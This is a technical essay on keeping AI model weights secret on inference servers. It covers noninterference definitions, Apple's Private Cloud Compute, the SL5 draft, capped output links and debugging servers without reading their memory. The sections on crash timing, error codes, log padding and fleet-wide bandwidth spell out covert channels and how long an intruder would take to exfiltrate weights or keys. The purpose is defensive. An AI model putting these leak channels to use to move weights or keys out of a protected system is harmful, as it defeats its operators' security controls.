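A company that needs latency in its logs can count the timing of each answer as part of the API output, since customers can measure it anyway. The log entry then meets the specification, but only if it is no more precise than what customers see. A log that records the time taken by every layer in microseconds would still violate it. The alternative is to send answers only at fixed times, which delays them for every customer.

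The overflow entry fails because of a symmetry in the model. In each layer of the 80-layer example model, an engineer can double every weight in one feed-forward matrix and halve every weight in the next without changing the layer's result. Suppose an intermediate value in layer 37 is 40,000 with the original weights and 80,000 with the rescaled ones. The largest number in a common 16-bit format is 65,504, so only the second value overflows. If the server then repeats the step in a 32-bit format, both sets of weights give the same answer, but only the rescaled weights produce the log entry.

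The entry names one of 80 layers, so it carries less than 7 bits, but someone who can send requests and read the log could adjust a prompt until the overflow just disappears, and so estimate an intermediate value. Engineers can also use the rescaled weights for testing by loading both versions, sending them the same requests and comparing every side output. Any difference needs an explanation, though finding none proves little.

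### When the answers already determine the weights

The definition allows more leakage as the server answers more requests. Suppose a model has a single weight, a whole number from 0 to 15, and its API reveals whether the weight is at least as large as the number in the request. Four well-chosen requests identify the weight. After that, there is no other weight with the same answers to compare it with, so the definition allows the server to log it.

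In this case the log entry is harmless, because the customer could have worked out the weight too. With a large model, the answers might determine the weights in principle even though calculating them was infeasible in practice. The definition would then permit a full memory dump. Sabelfeld and Sands describe this flaw in delimited release. If a program may release an encrypted secret, and no two secrets have the same encrypted form, the program may also release the secret itself.

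It's hard to say when a real server would reach this point, but there is a lower limit. The example model's 70.6 billion weights take up 1.13 trillion bits at 16 bits each. An answer of 500 tokens carries at most about 8,500 bits, so determining arbitrary weights takes at least 133 million answers. A fleet of 1,000 servers that each handle 10 requests per second produces that many in 3.7 hours. Real text carries much less information per token, so the true time is longer, and some weights may matter so little that no answer ever reveals them. Still, a company can't rely on a guarantee without knowing how long it will hold.

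Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022), in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, used a different kind of definition in their Knox framework. A hardware security module is a small device that stores secret keys and uses them on request, for example to sign certificates. Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, explain that this definition compares the real device with an imaginary one made up of the specification and a program called an emulator. The emulator can send commands to the specification and read the responses, but it cannot see the specification's secrets. If the emulator can always reproduce what the real device outputs, those outputs reveal nothing beyond what the specification allows.

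For a model server, the emulator is a program E that has no access to the weights and computes every side output from the requests, the environment and the API outputs so far:

O(W, r, e) = E(r, e, A(W, r, e)) for all W, r and e

E must also be fast enough to run in practice. Otherwise it could try every possible set of weights until one reproduced the recorded answers, and the gap would remain. The four log entries are then easy to classify. E can count the tokens in a request or an answer, but it can't in practice compute whether layer 37 overflowed.

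The specification needs to treat random numbers separately, because most services use them to choose each token according to the model's probabilities. If it counts them as part of the environment, the server is allowed to log them, and an attacker who sees the log can learn more from the answers. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.6, so it says "yes" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.6. From 10,000 answers alone, an attacker can estimate that probability with a typical error of 0.005. With the random numbers, the attacker can find the highest one that gave "yes" and the lowest that gave "no". The probability lies between these two numbers, which are on average only 0.0002 apart.

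The specification should therefore treat the random numbers as a second secret. Zhao (2024) extended information-preserving refinement to hardware security modules that generate random numbers, and a model server would need a similar extension.

### Crashes as specified transitions

Goguen and Meseguer left fault-tolerant computing out of their approach, and many later definitions compare only runs that end normally. A specification for model servers has to include a crash as an ordinary step, because some of the largest side outputs appear after a failure. From any state, a fault takes the server to a failed state, in which it outputs one fixed record, erases the memory that held the weights and restarts. The specification should also cover the crash handler and the error-reporting client, since they run during this step.

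The crash handler could have a policy that lets it write only the crash record, rather than an exemption as trusted software. Goguen and Meseguer considered such exemptions unnecessarily dangerous and preferred a precise policy for each subsystem.

Whether the record itself passes depends on what the customer receives. If the request returns an error, the API has already revealed the failure, so E can reproduce an entry that reads "request failed". If the server silently retries the request on another machine and the customer receives a normal answer, the same entry may not pass, because the weights could have caused the crash. A random hardware fault is part of the environment, so an entry about it passes in both cases.

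The time of a crash can also carry information. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) shows that a program can leak more than one bit by stopping or failing to stop, contrary to common belief. Its example program counts upwards from zero, printing each number, and enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret, so the last number printed is the secret. Several analysis tools of the time accepted such programs, and a deliberate stack overflow worked as well as an endless loop. The program leaked a 32-bit secret in under six seconds.

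Askarov and colleagues also proved that, within a single run, a program that passes these tools' checks can do no better than this kind of search, which takes twice as long with each additional bit. They estimated that the search would take 18.5 days for a 50-bit credit card number and considered a 128-bit key out of reach.

However, a server that restarts automatically gives an attacker many runs, and each run can leak a different part of the secret. Suppose an intruder controls the serving program and makes it crash at a chosen second in the first 256 seconds after each start. The timing of each crash conveys 8 bits, so 16 crashes convey a 128-bit key. With three minutes to reload the model after each crash, this takes about 82 minutes on one server. Sending a terabyte of weights this way would take 10,000 servers almost 1,000 years.

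Crash timing therefore endangers keys but poses little danger to the weights themselves. However, a thief who has already copied the encrypted weight files needs only the key to read them. A separate program should decrypt the files so that the serving program never holds the key. Operators can also stop a server from restarting after several crashes in a row.

### What existing proofs cover

Researchers have proved properties of this kind for real systems, but the systems were small. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with about 10,000 lines of C code, proved that the code matches a detailed specification. They later proved that, in suitable configurations, the kernel stops information from flowing between programs that should be separate. *Ironclad Apps* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2014) describes a full stack of verified software, including a kernel, drivers, cryptographic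 libraries and four applications. A remote user can check that the machine is running this software, whose behaviour the specification describes completely.

Knox went further by including the hardware. In three case studies, its proofs ruled out hardware bugs, software bugs and timing leaks. But it compared the specification directly with the circuit, which was too large a step for its automatic solver when the device used public-key cryptography. Its successor, Parfait, divides the comparison into five levels, from the specification down to the circuit, and proves each neighbouring pair separately. Athalye and colleagues used it to verify a certificate-signing device with 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of hardware description against a 40-line specification. The attacker in their model can set every input wire and read every output wire at every clock cycle, so the proof also covers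 error messages that leak information.

| Work | What it established | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Goguen and Meseguer | A general definition of noninterference | Observations outside the output function, inference from permitted information, faults |
| Askarov and colleagues | A limit on leaks through termination in one run | Repeated runs, finer differences in timing |
| seL4 | Correct C code, separation between programs | Timing, devices with uncontrolled memory access, debug builds |
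| Ironclad Apps | Complete software stacks that follow their specifications | Timing, physical attacks |
| Knox | Hardware and software of three simple devices, including timing | Public-key cryptography |
| Parfait | Hardware and software of four devices, including timing | Electromagnetic radiation, temperature, power, fast processors |

A model server is much larger than any of these systems. PyTorch alone has more than a million lines of code, and much of NVIDIA's GPU software is closed-source. Parfait's proofs apply to simple processors, and its developers say that high-performance ones would need new ideas. A company that wants a proof soon therefore has to limit how much software and hardware the proof covers.

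Each of Parfait's devices, for example, repeatedly reads a command, loads its stored state, calculates a response, saves the new state and sends the response. Only the calculation uses the value of the secret, and the developer must write this step so that its duration depends on the command alone. The other steps move secret data without examining it, which makes them much easier to verify.

### Devices, derived data and debug builds

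The state machine does not count memory as an output, but on a real server a network card, another GPU or the management controller may be able to read memory directly. SGLang's feature for copying weights through the network card works this way. The specification can treat all memory that a device can read as an output to that device, but then the server fails the specification as soon as that memory holds weights. Alternatively, the specification can assume that the hardware blocks the device and list this assumption for someone to check. The seL4 proofs rely on such an assumption about devices that read and write memory directly.

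Data derived from the weights is easier to handle. A server holds quantised copies, cached attention data, activations and compiled code with embedded constants. The definition covers all of these without listing them, because we apply it by varying the weights and comparing the outputs. A log of activations fails this test, as a log of weights does, because its contents change with the weights.

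Automatic analysis tools instead label sensitive data, as *Scrash* does, and reject any labelled value that reaches a public output. They also reject an output that occurs only under a secret condition, such as a log line written only after an overflow. On a model server, nearly everything gets the label, as it does with *Scrash*, so these tools are practical only if the part that handles weights is small and separate.

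A proof also applies only to the build and settings that its developers analysed. The debug build of seL4 adds printing and inspection functions that the proofs do not cover. Another optional setting lets a program run its own code inside the kernel, which is useful for profiling but would defeat any separation between programs. The setting for verified builds turns such options off. A company that runs verified software needs to confirm that its production machines use the verified build and settings, and attestation can help with this.

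The proof must extend to the code that runs, unless the design fixes every byte of output. Stepwise development, in which engineers start with an abstract design and add detail, tends not to preserve security properties, according to *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*. For example, a design might specify 64-byte log records in which 40 bytes have a meaning and the other 24 may have any value. A program that fills those 24 bytes with leftover memory follows the design, but it could log 12 weights in every record.

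Under delimited release, debugging code can widen what a program may output even if it never runs, because the definition collects permitted releases from the whole program, including unreachable parts. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a branch that never runs has permission to release the square of a secret number, and the definition then accepts another branch that releases the square without permission. A disabled debugging function that may output statistics about a tensor could make the same statistics acceptable in production logs. The company should keep the list of exceptions in a separate policy that reviewers approve, instead of collecting it from the code.

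### Permitted operations that leak in combination

If E can compute each side output from the answers, it can also compute all of them together, so side outputs that meet the strict definition are safe in combination. Problems arise when a company adds exceptions or checks each operation separately.

Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that is allowed to record up to four digits of a credit card number at each purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits are recorded can learn the whole number from a few purchases. A diagnostic function that returns the sum of any range of weights has the same weakness. If the first four weights add up to 1.9 and the first three to 1.6, the fourth is 0.3, although neither sum alone reveals any single weight.

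Operations can also leak through shared memory, as in the earlier example of a checksum function and a network diagnostic that use the same buffer. A reviewer who checks each operation separately can miss this. Goguen and Meseguer avoided the problem by defining noninterference over every sequence of commands. A proof can cover all sequences by showing that every operation preserves a condition, such as "no buffer that a diagnostic function can return contains data derived from weights". The checksum function breaks this condition as soon as it copies the tensor into the shared buffer, before anything has left the server.

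Current AI chips do not prevent such combinations, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip controls access to its own memory and its security does not depend on trusting the CPU. The chip's firmware attests the sequence of tasks, so a verifier could detect an extra copying step between two approved tasks. The second is to run only fused kernels, which are GPU functions that combine many operations into one, after verifying that they cannot leak data alone or together. This needs no cooperation from the chip maker but means more work for the company.

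Fused kernels also leave fewer combinations. 200 separate functions allow 40,000 possible sequences of two and 8 million of three, while 10 fused functions allow 100 and 1,000. A proof that every function preserves a given condition doesn't have to check each sequence, but it is still easier with 10 functions to analyse instead of 200.

### Removing a channel, proving it independent or permitting a few codes

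A company can bring a side output into line with the specification in three ways. The simplest is to remove it. If the build contains no code for tensor dumps, that stream is always empty and nobody has to prove anything about its contents. Switching the feature off at launch gives weaker protection, because the proof then also depends on the launch settings. Removal is the right choice for tensor dumps and for administrative endpoints that return weights, because customers never need either.

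The company can keep routine logs and prove that they reveal nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal. If the serving program writes the log, the proof requires analysing that program. It is much easier to have a separate front end write the log. The front end receives requests and answers but has no access to the weights, so it is the emulator E. The proof then only has to show that the part of the server with the weights has no output except the answers it sends to the front end. This is an isolation property, closer to what seL4's developers have already proved. The front end can also log latency if the company counts timing as part of the API output.

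A compromised serving program could still hide weights in the answers, for instance in its choice of words. The specification forbids this because it permits only the answers the model itself would give, but isolation cannot enforce this rule. The company could recompute a sample of answers on a separately built server and look for differences, though ordinary rounding would also cause some.

The front end doesn't receive the reason when the model fails, so the company can permit the serving program to send a few error codes. These codes are a second exception, besides the answers, to the ban on output. Sabelfeld and Sands classify exceptions by what a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. An error-code policy should settle all four, for example by permitting 16 codes, letting only the security team change the list, sending all codes through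 one relay and limiting each server to 10 codes per second.

A company can calculate how much data could leak under such a policy if an intruder chose every code. With n codes and k events per second, the capacity is k log₂ n bits per second. With 16 codes, each event carries 4 bits, so 10 events per second carry at most 40 bits per second. At that rate, one server would need about 6,300 years to send a terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. But every server holds the same weights, so 10,000 servers each sending a different part would need less than eight months.

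| Arrangement | Maximum capacity | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| One server, 16 codes, 10 events per second | 40 bits/s | 6,300 years |
| 10,000 servers, same codes and rate | 400,000 bits/s | 7.6 months |
| The same fleet, with event times in milliseconds | 1.06 million bits/s | 87 days |
| 10,000 servers, one code per server per minute | 667 bits/s | 380 years |
| 10,000 servers at 10 events per second, only fleet-wide totals each minute | 6 bits/s | 42,000 years |

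As the third row shows, if a program can choose which of 100 milliseconds to send each event in, the timing adds more information than the code itself. The relay can prevent this by passing on exactly one code every 100 milliseconds, with one of the 16 codes meaning that nothing happened.

An uncompromised program leaks much less than these limits. If one request in 1,000 causes an overflow, a code that reports it carries on average only 0.011 bits per request. The limits still matter because an intruder would not wait for real overflows. They protect only large secrets, because at 40 bits per second a 128-bit key can be sent in 3.2 seconds. This is another reason to keep the key away from the serving program.

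Fleet-wide totals are the best choice for any data that leaves the protected area. They can show, for example, that overflows doubled after a software update, which is often what engineers need to know first. They do not show which server is affected. That requires the individual codes, which have to stay inside, where software can use them to restart a server or take a faulty GPU out of service.

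## Running and repairing servers whose memory engineers may not read

Servers that report their faults only as codes still break down, and engineers have to repair them without reading their memory. Apple has run such servers since 2024 to protect its users' data. The SL5 draft standard proposes similar rules for protecting weights, but it is only at version 0.1 and leaves many details open. These are the most developed public designs, and neither quite fits a company that sells access to a secret model over the internet.

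### Apple's servers without a login

iPhones, iPads and Macs send AI requests that are too demanding for the device to Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC). The model needs the request unencrypted, so Apple had to stop its own staff from reading it. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers have no remote shell, no interactive debugger and no general-purpose logging. They run only code that Apple has signed for that particular server, and they can't load or compile new code after starting. An administrator who wants a debugger during an outage has no way to add one.

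Apple's engineers still receive logs and metrics, but only those that Apple specified and audited in advance. A program called splunkloggingd filters the logs before they leave the server, to prevent accidental disclosure. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple has published the program's source code and offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a configuration error that discloses data. Like the schema check for logs, the filter depends on a list written in advance. If the filter runs on the server whose logs it filters, an intruder who took over the server could try to bypass it. A relay on a separate machine would be a useful second barrier.

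Engineers and outsiders can still debug PCC's software away from the production servers. Apple's Virtual Research Environment runs the software in a virtual machine on a Mac, with a modified kernel and boot process but otherwise the same programs. Researchers can change the software, attach debugging tools and send requests to demonstration models. The production servers also have some debugging functions. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, recorded a contents page of Apple's security guide that lists "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities".

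The security company Trail of Bits called the design excellent in *PCC*, a commentary from the week of the announcement in 2024, but had two reservations. The first was that attestation gives users only a limited guarantee because Apple controls the attestation keys. The second was that outsiders could not judge the restricted logs without knowing which fields they contain. Trail of Bits had only Apple's blog post to go on, and Apple later released the filter's code, which partly answered the second reservation.

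### What carries over from user data to weights

Much of PCC would protect weights just as well. Without a shell or debugger, an engineer has no easy way to copy a tensor, whatever it holds. Random weights can replace the demonstration models. The ban on compiling code at runtime would be harder to adopt because, as Trail of Bits notes, AI software widely uses such compilation to speed up slow Python code. An operator would have to compile everything in advance, which it can do on the separate machine that already builds the compiler cache with random weights.

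Other parts of PCC work only because a request is short-lived. PCC deletes each request after answering it, and restarting a server destroys the key to its data disk. Weights, however, have to stay in memory for weeks, and the server loads them again after a restart. Apple also prevents anyone from steering a particular user's requests to a particular server, so an intruder who takes over one server sees only a small share of all requests. This does not protect weights, because a single server can hold a full copy.

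Small leaks matter less for weights than for user data, because a few dozen weights are useless, while a single log line containing a customer's medical question is a serious leak. A company that protects only weights can therefore let more varied logs leave its servers than Apple does, as long as it limits their total volume. Apple's five core requirements for PCC don't include such a limit.

A user's device checks a PCC server's attestation against a public log of software releases before it sends anything. For weights, the company's own key server checks the attestation, and an insider could still approve an image that leaks the weights. An internal append-only log of approved images would at least leave a record that the insider couldn't erase.

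### The extension to Google Cloud

In 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud, where requests run on infrastructure that Apple neither owns nor operates (InfoQ, 2026). The servers combine NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. The extension makes PCC more relevant to other AI companies, many of which rent NVIDIA GPUs and can't use Apple's custom hardware.

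According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the ban on privileged access remains in force and covers the firmware and the host's operating system as well as the protected virtual machine, so Apple doesn't rely on the virtual machine's isolation alone. Google Cloud reports that Google and Apple built an open-source host stack (the software beneath the virtual machine) that outsiders can inspect. Otherwise, a debugging function hidden in the host would be an obvious way around the ban.

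Two other features of Apple's design would suit servers that hold model weights. Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input, and an operator should similarly keep the decryption key away from the serving program. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors, so stealing one attestation key isn't enough to forge the whole proof.

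Apple launched the service before all the protections were in place and planned to add the rest during a summer preview. Its first months are therefore not evidence of how easily engineers can run such servers under the full restrictions.

### Weight Enclaves and the cap on outgoing data

Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first version of their rules covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It has no sections on audit logs, incident response or maintenance. Later versions are due to build on existing government standards. Several rules in the first version would still change how engineers debug a server.

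| Rule in the SL5 draft | Effect on debugging |
|---|---|
| Weight Enclaves run only tested and signed code, with no interactive coding | An engineer submits a finished program and can't try out commands |
| Two people authorise operations on weights, including a custodian with the highest clearance | No engineer can load the real weights into a test server alone |
| The AI chip denies the host access to sensitive memory, even for administrators | Debuggers and dump tools on the host get no tensor contents |
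| Each enclave is in one building and has no direct network link to another enclave | Engineers can't directly compare tensors from servers in two enclaves |
| Visitors without the highest clearance need an escort, who logs their activities | A chip maker's technician works under supervision |
| Hardware limits the data that leaves an enclave | Full dumps and detailed logs stay inside |

The hardware limit is meant to stop theft even if nobody notices the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify its value. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs only a tenth of a model, which for a one-terabyte model, for example, is 100 gigabytes. To make stealing that much take at least a year, the whole enclave could send at most 3.2 kilobytes per second, or about 800 tokens of text at four bytes per token.

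A public service would need far more bandwidth than the limit allows. If 1,000 servers each answer 10 requests per second with 500 tokens per answer, they send 20 megabytes per second, over 6,000 times the limit. At that rate, 100 gigabytes would take 83 minutes to send. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. Their network has no connection to the internet and is for development and internal use, such as automated research. An operator can save bandwidth there by stripping out the model's reasoning text, combining results or moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave.

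A company that sells answers to the public can still send its logs, telemetry and crash dumps over a separate cable with a strict cap on the data rate. At 3.2 kilobytes per second, a one-kilobyte fault report takes about a third of a second to send, while a full dump of one 80-gigabyte GPU takes about 290 days. The cap doesn't cover the answers, so the company has to guard those by other means, such as recomputing a sample of them.

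### One GPU memory fault, from alert to repair

Suppose a company runs a mixture-of-experts model with 80 layers on 1,000 servers. In each layer, every token goes to one of 64 experts. The GPU function that distributes a batch of 4,096 tokens has a bug that makes it write past the end of a buffer when one expert receives between 513 and 1,024 tokens. This happens once in 100 million requests. The fleet handles 864 million requests a day, so the bug crashes about nine servers a day.

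After each crash, the server sends a fault code for an illegal memory access, erases its memory and restarts within three minutes. The on-call engineer sees that the codes come from different servers, which suggests a software fault. If they all came from one server, a technician would replace the GPU. The code doesn't identify the function or the request, whereas in an ordinary company the engineer would already have a stack trace and could log in to investigate.

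To find the function, the engineer asks for GPU dumps without memory contents. The company first has to approve the changed launch settings, and it enables the dumps on only 50 servers because the error checks slow the GPU. With nine crashes a day across 1,000 servers, the first dump takes about two days to arrive. It stays inside the protected area because it may contain register contents. A converter extracts the function's name, the error type and the tensor shapes, and only this record of a few kilobytes leaves the area. A full dump would also have shown how many tokens each expert had received.

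The engineer now tries to reproduce the fault on a separate machine with the same type of GPU, random weights and made-up text. The machine holds no secrets, so the engineer can use any debugging tool on it. But the random weights spread the tokens evenly, at about 64 per expert, and nothing crashes. The engineer then alters the weights so that one expert receives all 4,096 tokens. This doesn't cause a crash either, because the function uses different code for loads above 1,024 tokens.

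Normally, the engineer would run the real model on the failing batch and probably see the fault on the first try. A company can find more of these faults without the real model by testing with dummy weights chosen to produce very large values, zeros or uneven loads. A test that raised one expert's load in steps of 100 tokens would have found this bug.

Since the dummy weights have failed, the investigation moves into the enclave, where the front end has saved the failing batch. The engineer writes a program that replays the batch with the real weights and reports the heaviest load on any expert, tests it on dummy weights and submits it for review. With a debugger, an engineer gets each answer in seconds, but if each review takes half a day, ten questions asked one at a time take a working week, so putting several into one program saves time. A company that deletes every request, as Apple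 does, cannot replay the batch, so its engineers have to keep trying with dummy weights.

Two people approve the run before the enclave loads the weights. One is a weight custodian, as the SL5 draft requires. The other should be an engineer who knows GPU code, because a custodian might not notice that a program returns more data than it appears to. The company can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key between them. A single on-call engineer therefore can't start the run alone at night, and the work has to wait unless the company keeps two people on call.

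The program reports layer 23 and 628 tokens. The approvers check that the result has the agreed format and release it. With 80 possible layers and at most 4,096 tokens, a result in that format can carry less than 19 bits of information. Longer results need closer scrutiny. The engineer never sees the loads on the other 63 experts, which might have revealed a second bug.

Once the engineer knows the number 628, they can set the dummy weights to reproduce the crash and fix the function in an ordinary debugger. But the fix needs a new image, a review, a signature and a change to the key policy before it reaches any server. In an ordinary company, the engineer could patch one server within minutes to see whether the fix worked.

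Finally, the company destroys the encryption key for the session's files, which makes the dumps, the replay results and the saved batch unreadable. If the fix then turns out to be wrong, the engineer has to wait for another crash and start again, so the company can delay destroying the key until the fix has run in production for a week. Destroying the key also removes evidence if the crash was part of an attempted break-in, so the security team should rule that out first.

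Even if all this takes two weeks instead of a day, the delay does little harm for a fault this rare. Nine crashes of three minutes each take up 27 of the 1.44 million server-minutes in a day. But if a customer found a request that caused the crash every time, six such requests per second would keep all 1,000 servers down, and the front end would have to block the request long before anyone understood the fault.

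### Emergency access

Many cloud services have break-glass access, an emergency login with wide powers. Apple considers it exceptionally difficult to limit such a login while someone is using it. An administrator trying to rescue data from a failing server could copy sensitive data by accident, and criminals look for these credentials because of the access they give. Apple therefore built no emergency login into PCC and no way to widen anyone's access while a server is running.

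A model server can do without a way for engineers to read its memory more easily than most systems can, because it holds little data that exists nowhere else. A company can erase a model server and load the same weights onto another, whereas losing a database server may mean losing customers' records. If a new release brings down the whole fleet, the company can return to the previous release, provided the key policy still includes that release's hash.

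In an emergency, one engineer should therefore be able to take actions that reveal nothing, such as stopping a server, erasing it, blocking a request or restoring the previous release. Reading memory should require two people, however long the outage lasts.

Sometimes the previous release will also fail, for example because a certificate has expired or a replacement GPU needs a newer driver. For these cases, the company can prepare a diagnostic image that records faults in more detail but still has no shell, and approve its hash before anyone needs it. Some risk remains, and the SL5 draft includes a caution from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider the dangers of two-person approval where public safety requires an immediate response. For a hospital that depends on the model, a fallback from another supplier would be better protection than an emergency login to the company's servers.

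### Logs for the defenders

Security teams raise the main objection to restricted logs. They often detect intruders through small irregularities, such as a program that starts at an odd hour, and reconstruct a break-in from records that nobody expected to need. Microsoft could not establish how Storm-0558 got a Microsoft signing key, partly because it had not kept the logs. If a serving program reports only codes, an intruder who controls it can keep sending the code for "no fault".

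Trail of Bits warned that PCC could be less reliable because Apple gave up some of its ability to monitor the servers. It also warned that Apple's AI teams might miss distribution drift, in which users' requests gradually diverge from the training data and the answers get worse.

The best response is to record a lot and keep nearly all of it inside the protected area. The example fleet in the discussion of monitoring traffic writes a gigabyte of logs per second, or 86 terabytes a day. If the logs compress to a tenth of their size, 90 days of them take up about 780 terabytes, which is a modest storage expense for a company with 8,000 GPUs. Detection software can search the logs there and send out only an alarm code, and software that looks for distribution drift could do the same.

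Internal logs are less convenient in an investigation, though. Outside specialists, whom companies often call in after a break-in, would have to work on site under escort. If an intruder has been in two enclaves, investigators have to combine the evidence without a direct network link between the enclaves. An intruder who reaches the log store may also be able to edit it.

A data diode can prevent intruders from editing logs. It is a link that carries data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If the servers send their logs through a diode to a write-once store inside the protected area, an intruder on the servers can add false lines but can't read or delete old ones. The servers get no confirmation that a line has arrived, so they should number the lines to reveal gaps.

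A company might prefer to point the diode outwards, so that the logs survive even if an intruder takes over the whole enclave. But the intruder could also send the weights out through the diode, so it needs the same cap on volume as any other exit.

The company can prove the logs' integrity without exporting them. Once a minute, the log store computes a 32-byte hash of everything it has received and sends it outside, which comes to 17 megabytes a year. After a break-in, investigators can use the hashes to check whether anyone has altered the stored logs. But a compromised log store could send an encryption key in place of a hash, so it should never hold the key to the weights.

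Fixed schemas are enough for routine detection, such as counting restarts and failed attestations, but they are as poor at detecting unforeseen attacks as unforeseen faults. The company can reduce this weakness by letting security staff add fields to the internal logs freely and requiring approval only for fields exported from those logs.

How much the remaining loss matters depends on what the company wants to protect. A hardware cap limits the theft of weights even if detection fails, so a company concerned only with weights can accept weaker detection. The cap doesn't stop an intruder from sabotaging the model, stealing a key or copying a short description of a training method. To guard against these threats, a company needs detailed internal logs and enough cleared staff to read them.

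### Costs and published practice

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues contains no cost figures, and Apple's announcement of the Google Cloud extension gives none for speed, staff or downtime. However, the draft requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the areas that house these systems, which allows a rough estimate of staffing. Covering one area around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or 8.4 full-time jobs before holidays and sick leave. The company also has to repeat background checks every 13 months for people with the highest clearance. A large AI company could easily afford this, but it may struggle to find enough GPU engineers who can pass the checks and will accept the restrictions.

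Anthropic has published a white paper on confidential inference, which can protect users' data, the model or both. Its topics include how to load a model into an enclave and how to build the enclave's software, which is when someone decides which debugging tools the image contains. The white paper gives design principles but doesn't describe how Anthropic's engineers repair production servers. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors don't necessarily endorse it.

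Apple has also published evidence about operations in a SOC 3 report, a standard form of public audit report (Apple, 2026). It covers Apple's controls over the system that provisions PCC servers, from May 2025 to April 2026. Business customers look for such documents. Pepper (2025), in *Apple Intelligence*, wrote that enterprise security demands verifiable controls and a solid paper trail. But provisioning means putting servers into service, so another company can't use the report to estimate how much longer repairs will take.

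### Measures in order of difficulty

Any operator can take these steps now, mostly by changing settings and procedures:

1. Encrypt the weight files and restrict access by role, as RAND recommends, and put a proxy in front of the server that passes on only approved endpoints.
2. Turn off crash dumps, variable capture in error reports and full tensor printing wherever programs handle weights. Have the serving program refuse to start if someone has turned them back on.
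3. Run the production software with a small random model, make it crash in several ways and list every file and connection that results. Repeat this after each update.
4. Delete dumps, traces and profiler files within days, but keep the records of who copied them for years.
5. Build a collection of awkward dummy weights and try it first whenever a server fails.

The next steps take more engineering work but no new kinds of hardware:

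6. Send all logs and metrics through one relay with a fixed schema and a limit on the fleet's total output. Keep the detailed logs inside.
7. Practise restoring the previous release until one engineer can do it alone at night, then remove shells, debuggers and tensor dumps from the production image.
8. Require two people to approve any debugging run that uses the real weights, and to approve the release of its results.
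9. Run the serving software in trusted execution environments on current processors and GPUs, and release the key to the weights only to an approved image with debugging off.

The remaining measures need new buildings, new chips or new proofs:

10. Move the servers into dedicated, guarded areas with a hardware cap on outgoing data. A company has to plan such buildings years in advance.
11. Buy AI chips that control access to their own memory and resist tampering. Chip makers have to include these features in the design, so buyers must ask for them early. They should also test a sample on delivery to confirm that the host can't read the protected memory.
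12. Prove that the part of the system with the weights has no output except the answers and a few fault codes. The relay and the front end are small enough to be realistic first targets, while a proof for a complete GPU software stack is much further off.
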